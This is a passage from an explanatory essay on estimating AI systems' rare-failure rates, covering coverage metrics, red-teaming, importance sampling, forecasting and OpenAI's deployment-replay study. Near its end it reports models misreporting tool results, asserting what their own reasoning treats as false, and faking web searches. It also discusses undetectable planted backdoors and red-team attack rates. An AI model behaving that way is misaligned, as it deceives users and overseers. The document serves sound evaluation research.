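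On two sets of programming tasks, tests guided by the requirements found 49% and 57% of the faults, compared with 18% and 24% for tests guided by the lines of code. The requirement-guided tests still missed around half the faults. This method also relies on a language model to judge which requirements each test covers, and that judgement can be wrong.

A list of test situations can't include one that nobody thought of. Using a list also means treating each situation as uniform, so one passed test in fog counts as covering fog. A single pass is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 95% in that situation, by the calculation behind the rule of three.

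### Combinations of features

Some failures happen only when two conditions occur together, such as low sun and a wet road. If a tester describes road scenes by 20 yes-or-no features, there are 2^20, or just over a million, possible combinations. But there are only 190 pairs of features, each with four possible settings, and every test covers one setting of each pair. Eight well-chosen tests are enough to cover every setting of every pair, and fewer than 100 can cover every setting of every group of three.

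*Combinatorial testing* checks combinations of a few factors at a time. Sekhon (2019), in *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning*, cites evidence that nearly all software failures come from interactions between only a few factors. If that were true of neural networks, a small test suite could find most of their failure modes. This is doubtful when the factors are pixels, because tiny changes to hundreds of pixels together can change the label a network gives an image, even when no two or three of those changes would.

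Counting combinations of meaningful features is a more promising way to measure coverage. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, describe a method that uses a second network to reduce each image to a short list of features, then measures how many combinations of those features the tests include. They report that this measure correlates strongly with finding faults. Its usefulness still depends on whether the second network's features include the ones that cause failures.

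### Coverage of internal states

Programmers often measure what share of a program's lines their tests run, because tests won't catch a fault in a line they never run. The 2017 paper "DeepXplore" proposed an equivalent for neural networks called *neuron coverage*, which is the share of a network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. If 900 of 1,000 neurons exceed the threshold during testing, neuron coverage is 90%.

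Full neuron coverage turned out to be very easy to achieve. Sekhon found that two inputs could give 100% coverage of LeNet-1, a small classifier of handwritten digits, because most inputs activate all its neurons. Those two inputs left many errors undetected. Sekhon proposed a stricter measure based on combinations of active and inactive neurons in neighbouring layers. Across three digit classifiers, 550 inputs chosen to raise coverage reached 98.5% on the original measure but only 31% on the new one. A stricter measure is less misleading, but its strictness doesn't show that satisfying it would reveal more faults.

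Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) explain in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* why activating a neuron is not equivalent to running a line of code. A line of code either runs or has no effect, whereas a neuron produces a continuous value, can affect the answer even when it counts as inactive, and works together with the others in its layer. Images of a single digit may be enough to activate a group of neurons without testing how those neurons respond to the other nine digits.

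Larger studies then checked whether higher coverage goes with better testing or better networks:

- Dong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, compared eight coverage measures on 100 image classifiers. They trained 25 and made the other 75 by retraining those on images altered to cause errors. Raising coverage did not make the networks more robust.
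- Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, used five networks and four sets of images. They found no correlation between coverage and the number of faults that natural images revealed. A measure of how varied the images were did correlate with faults, and it needs no access to the network.
- Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven measures on five transformer language models. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs that were merely noisy.

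The last result suggests that these measures respond to new inputs, whether or not those inputs cause errors. Consistent with this, Ren and colleagues also found that coverage tracked the diversity of a test suite in most of their 33 comparisons. Using coverage to guide the creation of new tests increased the number of error-causing inputs by less than 5%.

A defender of coverage can reply that its purpose is to give developers a target for testing, not to find faults. On the textbook definition that Kim and colleagues use, a coverage criterion sets out what a test suite must contain, so developers know when they have met it. A measure could do this well without predicting how many faults a suite will find. Kim and colleagues also warn against treating coverage as the same thing as diversity.

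A coverage measure can serve as a target only if it never falls when someone adds a test. Kim and colleagues show that the replacement Yuan and colleagues propose, which is based on how widely neurons' outputs vary, can fail this condition. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, though the larger suite includes every test in the smaller one. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the score then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, order alone could lower it by as much as 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop testing.

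The reply is a reasonable defence of coverage as a way of organising work, but not of the original version, because two inputs can meet its target. Accepting it also means giving up the claim that coverage measures reliability, which is the claim that matters for a comparison with people. Even 98% neuron coverage gives almost no information about how often a network fails.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

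None of these measures can show how much remains outside the list. If the tests are a random sample of real cases, the failures themselves give a clue. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, was originally a way to estimate the chance of meeting a species that a survey had not yet recorded. Applied to testing, it says:

chance that the next test shows a new failure mode ≈ number of modes seen exactly once / number of tests

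Suppose a tester runs 10,000 cases and sorts the failures by cause. Some causes appear dozens of times, and 12 appear only once. Dividing 12 by 10,000 gives an estimate that 0.12% of further cases, or about one in 830, would fail from a cause not seen before.

A test picked at random from the 10,000 has a 12 in 10,000 chance of showing a failure mode absent from the other 9,999, because only 12 of the tests showed a failure mode that no other test showed. The next test has nearly the same chance of showing a failure mode absent from the first 10,000.

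This argument assumes that the tests and the future cases are independent draws from the same operating distribution. A suite of rewordings breaks this assumption and leaves few modes that appear only once. A search guided towards failure also breaks it, because the search changes how often each mode appears. The estimate no longer applies if the system moves to a new hospital or a new country.

The estimate also depends on how the tester groups the failures. If the 12 single failures share one cause, they become one mode seen 12 times and the estimate falls to zero. If the tester treats every failure as its own mode, the estimate becomes the whole failure rate. To make the grouping less arbitrary, Aghababaeyan and colleagues use a separate network to describe each misread image by its features, then group images that look alike and that the tested network misread in similar ways. They count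 each group as one fault, which assumes that its members share a cause.

Even with good grouping, a count of 12 is so small that the true chance could easily be 50% lower or higher. An estimate of zero would not mean that no failure modes remain, since the rule of three still limits what 10,000 tests can exclude. The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the unseen failures are. The formula works for people's errors as well, but a fingerprint examiner who makes one mistake in 100 pairs gets an estimate of 1% from a single event, which is too little to rely on.

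### Flaws that testing cannot find

Some flaws may never appear in any sample because somebody has hidden them. Whoever trains a network can plant a *backdoor*, a behaviour that only a secret pattern in the input will trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest developer can add a backdoor to any model so that no feasible amount of testing, using only inputs and outputs, will reveal it. For certain training methods, even an inspector with the weights and the training data could not detect the backdoor.

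The proof rests on standard cryptographic assumptions of the kind that protect digital signatures. Finding the trigger by testing would be as hard as forging a signature. The result concerns deliberate sabotage, so it gives no reason to think ordinary training produces such flaws by accident.

A hidden backdoor would hardly affect a failure rate measured on ordinary cases, because those cases would almost never contain the trigger. The measured rate could be accurate for everyday use even though anyone who knew the trigger could make the system fail at will. A backdoor can stay hidden only if there are too many possible inputs to test them all. If a network can receive only 860,672 different inputs, a tester can run every one and find all those on which it misbehaves.

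## Searching for failures and estimating their rate

When a system has too many possible inputs to test them all, testers can deliberately search for inputs that make it fail, which is called *red-teaming*. The searcher may be a person, a second model that writes prompts, or an algorithm that calculates how each pixel of an image affects a network's output and adjusts the pixels to push the output towards an error. A search like this can show that a failure exists, but it can't by itself show how often that failure happens.

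### Why a found failure is not a failure rate

Suppose a red team sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts and gets harmful answers to 300 of them. The team's *attack success rate* is 30%, but ordinary users may get a harmful answer once in a million requests. The rates can differ this much because the team kept whatever worked and dropped the rest. Kaur points out that such a rate depends on the search procedure, the scoring rule and the number of attempts as well as on the model.

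The number of attempts alone can greatly change the result. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a certain prompt harmfully, a team that samples one answer will succeed 10% of the time, while a team that samples ten and counts any harmful answer as a success will succeed 65% of the time. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that such differences undermine many published claims that one system is safer than another.

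A search is much better at showing what a model is capable of. If a tester can reproduce a harmful answer, and the chance of a false alarm was only 1%, Kaur estimates that the finding multiplies the odds that the model can produce such answers by 100. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence. Jones, Tong and colleagues note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that searches can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones if testers look in the wrong place.

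### Correcting for the search

*Importance sampling* lets testers concentrate on dangerous cases and still estimate the true failure rate. Testers sample dangerous cases more often than these cases actually occur, then weight each failure by its true frequency divided by its sampling frequency.

Suppose one road scene in 1,000 is dangerous, and a driving model crashes in 1% of dangerous scenes and in no others. Its true crash rate is one in 100,000 scenes. In 10,000 scenes drawn at their natural frequencies, a tester would see about ten dangerous ones and probably no crash. If the tester instead made half the scenes dangerous, the model would crash about 50 times. Without correcting for the extra dangerous scenes, the tester would estimate a crash rate of 0.5%, which is 500 times too high.

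Dangerous scenes make up 0.001 of real driving and 0.5 of the test, so each crash gets a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. The weights of the 50 crashes add up to 0.1, and dividing by 10,000 tests gives a crash rate of one in 100,000, which is the true rate. Seeing 50 crashes without the extra dangerous scenes would have taken about 5 million tests.

The correction works only if the search can reach every kind of failure. Suppose one scene in 10,000 contains a mirrored lorry, and the model also crashes in half of those scenes. The true crash rate is then six in 100,000. If the tester's software never generates mirrored lorries, the estimate stays at one in 100,000, and the 50 observed crashes make it look precise.

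The result is also poor if the software generates these lorries too rarely. If they appear in one test scene in 100,000, each crash with one gets a weight of ten. About 19 in 20 runs of 10,000 tests will include no such crash and will give the same low estimate as before. Most of the remaining runs will include one, which raises the estimate to about 100 in 100,000, or 17 times the true rate. The average over many runs is correct, but the estimate from almost any single run is badly wrong.

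### Driving, walking and writing

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, applied both ideas to a simulated racing car and a simulated human body that had to stay standing. After training, the simulated body fell about once in 110,000 attempts, too rarely to show what caused the falls. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict failures, using records from earlier versions that failed more often. They then tested the final version in the situations where the second network predicted a high risk of failure.

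| Task | Random tests needed | Guided tests needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure of the car | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find one failure of the body | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the car's failure rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the body's failure rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

The first two rows give medians over five trained systems, and the last two are for 95% confidence. The savings in testing are much smaller for estimating a rate than for finding a failure. Testers looking for one failure can keep trying the most dangerous kind of situation, but to estimate the rate they have to include every kind that ever causes a failure. Uesato and colleagues show that the most efficient estimate oversamples each situation in proportion to the square root of its chance of failure. A situation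 100 times as likely to cause a failure should therefore get only ten times as much extra testing.

Their method assumes that the final system fails in ways related to its earlier failures. A simpler search, which reran the situations that had caused failures in training, found no failures in one version of the body that could still fall. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the body, 36 never fell in random tests, so they could not use those tests to rank the 36. With guided testing, they identified a version more than three times as reliable as the one they would have chosen by random testing.

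Researchers at the University of Michigan have since developed this approach for self-driving cars. Mcity, the university's centre for vehicle testing, describes a simulation that cuts out uneventful driving and keeps the moments that demand action, such as another driver running a red light. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose that an independent examiner use importance sampling to estimate a car's crash rate in simulated traffic. They would add a fixed set of manoeuvres modelled on the human driving test, partly because, in a study they cite, over 90% of self-driving cars' crashes involved no unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. A search limited to unusual dangers would not cover the conditions in which most of these crashes happened.

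Very rare outputs from language models raise the same problem. Wu and Hilton explain in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) that ordinary sampling can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, because both will almost always produce zero failures. Estimates are also hard to judge. A guess of one in 100,000 when the truth is one in a billion is off by only 0.001 percentage points, but by a factor of 10,000. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes scoring rules for such small probabilities.

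In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling to estimate how often a model gives harmful answers to a single prompt. They alter the model's internal signals so that it gives harmful answers more often. They then weight each answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered model would. Software can calculate both probabilities exactly. With 500 samples, they could estimate harm rates of around one in 10,000, a rate at which 500 ordinary samples would usually contain no harmful answers. Overall, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct testing.

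The same study shows that checking one answer per prompt can miss most of the requests that sometimes get a harmful answer. The researchers sent five models 313 harmful requests. One model, Llama-3.1-8B, answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it gave its most likely answer to each. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Harmless-looking changes in wording also affected the risk. For one request, they raised another model's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer from five in a trillion to about one in 700.

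Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights and relies on another model to recognise harmful answers. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample from the unaltered model and periodically shift effort towards half-written answers that seem more likely to end in a failure.

All these methods cause failures on purpose. This is harmless if the failure is a simulated crash, but may not be if a capable agent has access to real systems. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives this as a reason to study forecasts that don't require observing a severe failure.

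### Forecasting from near misses

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, developed such a forecast. They start from a query's *elicitation probability*, p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if a test set produces no failures, some of its queries will have a higher p than others. The forecast uses these queries to predict the highest p among a much larger number of queries.

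The method converts each p into a score, −log(−log p), and ranks the queries. It then plots the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each is, fits a straight line, and extends it. Suppose the top query in 100 has a p of one in a million, and the top query in 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. With only these two points, the line gives:

| Rarity of the query | Score | Elicitation probability |
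|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 1 in 1 million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% (forecast) |

The score rises by about 0.41 with each tenfold increase in rarity. One such step takes p from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, shrinking the exponent to two-thirds of its size. Two more steps give the two forecasts, 10^(−2.67) and 10^(−1.78). A straight line through log p itself would instead add two to the exponent each time, which would predict certain failure at 1 in 100,000 and an impossible probability of 100 at 1 in a million.

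Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, partly supports the straight line. The largest values in big samples from many distributions converge to one of three patterns. In the Gumbel pattern, the logarithm of the share of values above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues assume their scores follow this pattern, based on a loose analogy with how models improve during training, so the main evidence for the method is how accurate its predictions are.

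For the main test, a model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 kinds of harmful technical information. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler baseline that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

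The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by about 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of 3,000, even if all the others were wrong by a full factor of ten. Many of these large errors were probably on tiny probabilities, since the average difference between forecast and truth was under two percentage points.

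The same line can be used to forecast *aggregate risk*, the chance of at least one failure across all queries. This risk can be high even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one. The method's forecasts of aggregate risk were off by an average of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the baseline.

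Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which software can compute without sampling. An attacker would be satisfied with any wording, so the researchers also ran a smaller test in which they sampled at least 100 answers per query and looked for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time. In another set of tests, models chose between acceptable and unacceptable actions under many operating instructions. The forecasts were wrong by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline.

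The method assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Once a model is released, attackers can change tactics and users find new uses for it. Jones and colleagues did not test either kind of change. Their simulated deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the test sets, whereas a popular model answers billions of queries.

### When the line bends

Schwarzer and Niekum tried the method on real messages that users sent to chatbots and that a filter had marked as toxic. They counted a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Chance alone would tend to make these forecasts slightly too high, so eleven underestimates point to a fault in the method's assumptions.

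They identify two possible causes. The scores may rise faster than a straight line among the rarest queries, or the deployment may include a rare kind of query that the test set lacks. They built an example of the second cause using a model that had to keep a password secret. Specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of them, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The forecast failed even though the test set and the deployment shared the same distribution, as the method assumes. If common queries carry little information about the rare ones, no method that uses only common queries can do better.

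Schwarzer and Niekum therefore retrained the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast, which cut the average squared error in the password test by a factor of about 60. In an early version, the forecast improved but the highest chance of revealing the password rose from about 11% to over 50%, because a model can also become predictable by failing more often. The researchers then blocked changes that would directly raise a prompt's risk. On the toxic messages, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2. The retrained models had at most 8 billion parameters.

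Angell and colleagues addressed a different weakness by estimating the chance of any harmful answer rather than of one exact sentence. Using 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, they forecast the worst cases in the other 70% well. But they split the requests at random, so versions of the same request could appear in both parts, which makes forecasting easier than it would be for new requests.

### Could anyone search for human failures this way?

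None of these methods works well on people. Forecasting from near misses requires knowing the chance of failure on each case, including cases the person nearly always gets right. To measure that chance, a fingerprint examiner would have to judge the same pair of prints hundreds of times, each time with no memory of having seen it.

Importance sampling also fails with people, because it assumes that their response to a case doesn't depend on how often similar cases appear. In the 2005 visual search experiment, volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when tools were rare. A tester who put tools in half the displays and then weighted the results would therefore underestimate how often people miss tools in work where tools are rare.

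Guided search is the hardest method to apply to people. An algorithm can calculate which change to each pixel will push a network towards an error, but nobody can make that calculation for a brain. Researchers have instead shown people *adversarial images*, which are pictures altered slightly to fool networks.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered pictures to fool ten networks at once, changing each pixel's brightness by up to 32 levels out of 255. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about 63 milliseconds each. In the test with cats and dogs, 29 of 35 people were less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. The same alteration added upside down reduced accuracy less, so noise alone does not explain the effect. When a picture showed neither of the two animals people could choose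 from, their choices matched the animal the alteration was designed to suggest more often than chance would predict.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report what appear to be the same data, with error rates four to nine percentage points higher than for the upside-down version. They then ran three experiments without a time limit, each with nearly 400 people. Participants saw two altered versions of one picture and chose which looked more like, say, a cat. They chose the same version as the networks about three to seven percentage points more often than chance. An effect remained even when no pixel changed by more than two levels. In one experiment at that setting, people's choices matched the alteration 52% of the time, while those of a network not used to design it matched 85.3% of the time.

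These are small biases in forced and sometimes strange choices, such as which of two omelettes looks more like a cat. People made relatively few mistakes when they only had to name what was in an altered picture, with no time limit.

Researchers dispute how much people and networks have in common here. Zhou and Firestone found in *Humans can decipher adversarial images* that people could often guess which label a network would give to a picture designed to fool it. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that the agreement was weak and came partly from educated guesses based on features such as colour. Agreement fell to near chance when they controlled for the choice of pictures and answers. Both studies included pictures with obvious distortions, so they bear less directly on the subtle changes that Veerabadran and colleagues tested.

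People resist this attack much better than networks do. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why it fails on people who have time to look. Human vision may be more robust in general, perhaps because the brain sends signals back from later stages of processing to earlier ones. Or people may be just as vulnerable to other images, which no one has found because the search algorithms were aimed at networks. The experiments can't show which explanation is right, because no one has yet been able to run such a search on the human visual system. How badly people do on the worst possible input is therefore largely unmeasured, and the lack of known human failures of this kind is weak evidence that none exist.

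## Whether the failures found in testing resemble those that occur in use

Developers can use a list of failures found in testing to fix the system. They can also use it to predict what will go wrong after release, or to compare the system with people who do the same job, but only if the failures on the list resemble the ones users will meet, both in kind and in relative frequency.

### How a list of failures can mislead

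Test writers usually choose inputs that are likely to cause trouble, because easy inputs take a long time to reveal anything. Suppose a bank tests a chatbot on 1,000 questions, then lets it answer a million from customers. The chance of failure on each kind of question is the same in both settings:

| Kind of question | Chance of failure | Number in testing | Failures in testing | Number in use | Failures in use |
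|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to get another customer's details | 30% | 600 | 180 | 10 | 3 |
| Questions about a fee that doesn't exist | 10% | 300 | 30 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Ordinary questions about accounts | 1% | 100 | 1 | 997,990 | about 9,980 |

The most common failure in testing, leaking customers' details, is the rarest in use, and testing found only one case of the most common failure in use, wrong answers about accounts. The bank may still be right to fix the leaks first, because a leak does far more harm than a wrong answer. But the 21% failure rate in testing does not indicate the rate in use, which is about 1%.

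If the bank knows how often customers ask each kind of question, it can correct the totals by weighting the results accordingly, as in importance sampling. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of failure that the suite leaves out. Suites tend to miss new kinds of failure because developers add a test after each incident to prevent a repeat. An old suite is therefore partly a record of past incidents, and testers who rely on it keep checking for the same kinds of failure.

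Testing also records a failure only if the grader recognises it. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) tested the small language model that Apple builds into its devices. They collected 3,019 short answers that the model gave with high stated confidence, of which 2,161 were wrong. They then trained a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using 15 features that a user can see, such as length and hedging. It scored 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A grader who judged by the same features, without an answer key, would do little better than chance. Graders can also distort the mix of failures. If grading software spots every offensive word but few invented facts, offensive words will make up a larger share of the recorded failures than of the actual ones.

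The test environment may differ from the real one. Pandey and colleagues tested the version of the model that app developers can use, not the specialised version that Apple evaluated in its own technical report. Apple's results could be accurate and still not apply to the apps people have on their phones. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) gives a smaller example from a personal-assistant agent. The test inputs for one program used a style of heading that the rest of the system never produced. The program passed all 12 tests, but in use it split its output into three messages instead of four.

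### Fixing many faults without gaining much reliability

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. John Musa's solution was to test on the operating distribution. The tester lists the operations users carry out, estimates from records how often each occurs, and chooses tests in the same proportions. Failures then occur in testing about as often as they would in use, and the most frequent ones tend to appear first. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini cited industrial projects in which later use had confirmed predictions made this way.

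As mentioned earlier, Edward Adams of IBM found in 1984 that about a third of the faults in IBM products each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one error every 50 years. Adams found that most of the benefit of fixing faults in advance came from a few faults that caused errors often and were found early in a product's life. For most faults found much later, a typical user did better to wait until a fault caused trouble before installing the fix, because a fix can introduce new faults.

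Boehm and Basili (2001), in *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List*, report an even more extreme figure. In nine large IBM products, which may be the ones Adams studied, about 0.3% of the defects caused about 90% of the downtime. At that rate, testers could fix 997 of a product's 1,000 defects and still leave about 90% of its downtime.

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) analyzes this problem mathematically. In one example, a program fails on 1.5% of real inputs. One large fault accounts for 1 percentage point, and five small faults account for 0.1 points each. The tester has six tests, and programmers fix every fault that the tests reveal. The goal is a failure rate of 1% or less, so the tester must find either the large fault or all five small ones.

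One approach is to draw all six inputs from real use. The alternative is to search, by aiming one test at each fault. In the example, the test aimed at the large fault has only a 1% chance of finding it. The result then depends on how good the tester is at finding the small ones:

| How the tester chooses six inputs | Chance of finding at least one fault | Chance of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
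| Draws them from real use | 8.7% | 5.8% |
| Searches, and always finds each small fault | 100% | 100% |
| Searches, with a 70% chance of finding each small fault | 99.8% | 17.6% |
| Searches, with a 50% chance of finding each small fault | 96.9% | 4.1% |
| Searches, always finds four small faults, and has a 1% chance of finding the fifth | 100% | 2.0% |

A tester with a 50% chance of finding each small fault almost always finds at least one fault, but reaches the goal less often than a tester who draws inputs from real use. The program's average failure rate is still slightly lower after searching, at 1.24% compared with 1.44%. The example slightly favors inputs from real use, because any of the six inputs might reveal the large fault, while only one of the six searches can find it.

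Frankl and colleagues call the example somewhat contrived, and they don't dismiss searching for faults, which works very well when testers know where the frequent failures are likely to be. But a tester who has found and fixed faults this way still doesn't know how reliable the program has become. Frankl and colleagues' analysis ranks faults only by how often they cause failures, so it leaves out the main reason to look for a rare fault, which is that it might kill someone.

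There is some evidence that faults found in testing at least show where later faults will be. In 2000, Fenton and Ohlsson reported that the parts of a system with the most faults before release were not the ones with the most afterwards. According to FORRT's *Quantitative analysis of faults and failures in a complex software system*, an online record of replications, two later studies found that they were the same parts. One of these studies, *A Second Replicated Quantitative Analysis of Fault Distributions in Complex Software Systems* (Galinac Grbac, Runeson and Huljenić, 2013), used five releases of a telecommunications system. Testers who know which part of a program has the most faults can better decide where to look, but they can't tell from this how often users will run into those faults.

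### Replaying real conversations with a new model

People ask a chatbot almost anything, so nobody can write down its operating distribution as a list of operations. But its developer has records of what people asked the previous version. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how a team at OpenAI used these records in 2026 to forecast how a new model would behave.

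The researchers took real conversations with the current model, removed details that could identify the users, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. They had the new model write the next reply, and another language model graded each reply for particular kinds of misbehaviour. They used the share of replies showing each kind to forecast its rate after release. Once the new model was in use, they graded its real conversations in the same way and compared the results with the forecasts.

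The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. All came from ChatGPT users who allowed OpenAI to use their data. The researchers left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat. For GPT-5.4 they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine involved misleading the user, for example by inventing the result of a web search. They revised these forecasts when they improved the replay software, after GPT-5.4's release but before they had seen how the model was behaving in use.

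They compared the forecasts with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that caused earlier models to misbehave. These difficult prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories. They were misleading about which failures were most common, much as in the bank example. GPT-5.4 broke the rules on violent content in 16.9% of its replies to the difficult prompts and the rules on sexual content in 6.7%. In real use, it broke the rules on violent content 13.7 times per 100,000 replies and those on sexual content 110.2 times. The difficult prompts produced no failures involving non-violent crime, but in real use there were 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

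The replays were better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Nine categories over three releases give 27 changes, and in 13 the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, while the difficult prompts did so in seven. The two methods gave different predictions in five cases, and the replays were right in all five.

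That is good evidence for replaying, but weaker than it appears from the totals. Three of the five cases concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. Extremist replies were also so rare in use that some of the real changes depended on only a few replies. At GPT-5.2's rate of 0.8 per 100,000, its sample of roughly 200,000 conversations would contain about two. Over all 27 changes, including the small ones, the replays were right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16.

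### Where the forecasts failed

Overall, the replays were no more accurate than a much simpler forecast, which assumes that each misbehaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. The replays came closer to GPT-5.4's real rate in 11 of the 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse, with no sign of an advantage (p = 0.66). GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which made the simpler forecast hard to improve on.

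Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories in which the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of these, the replays came closer to the actual rate than a forecast of no change did. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in all 11, and nobody can know in advance which categories they will be. Of the nine categories that changed less, the replays came closer in only three.

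Some individual forecasts were very good and others were poor. All these rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing the results of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true something its own reasoning treats as false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

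Replaying conversations correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misreport tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. But the forecast for another behaviour, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21, because it predicted a large fall and the rate tripled. Assuming no change would have been wrong by a factor of only about three. Across all the releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). Someone deciding whether to release a model cannot tell in advance which forecast will be badly wrong.

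These errors could have come from the replay software, which might not run the model exactly as ChatGPT does, or from changes in what users ask. To separate the two causes, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release. These inputs matched real use, so a consistent gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the software. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to these conversations with its replies to GPT-5.2's conversations. Both sets used the same software, so only the inputs could explain a difference.

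The software that generated the replies caused most of the largest errors, including the one for calculator hacking, because it differed from the system that runs ChatGPT. The team says it has since corrected this. If the software had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Tools are harder to reproduce, because a web search may return something different a month later.

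This is encouraging, since engineers can improve software more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But the study covered one family of models over about seven months, and people would make new requests of a model with new abilities. Users' behaviour may also shift while the model stays the same. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than from one release to the next. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during this time, which may explain some of the variation.

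An accurate forecast could still omit serious failures. The researchers used the same graders before and after release, so both the forecast and the result would omit any failure the graders can't recognise. For several categories, the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, so they would become less useful if future models didn't write their reasoning down.

### Rare failures, agents and outside testers

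OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Discovering a new kind of misbehaviour is harder than measuring a known one. The researchers looked for new kinds in about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations and found none. They calculated that this could rule out only those occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that their automated search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

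Calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1, was the only new kind of misbehaviour in the period. When the researchers later searched a replay of that release, they found it, so the method would have revealed the problem in advance. However, this is only one success, and the behaviour was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, but it would happen about 100 times in a billion conversations. OpenAI therefore still uses red-teaming and difficult prompts to look for rare and serious failures.

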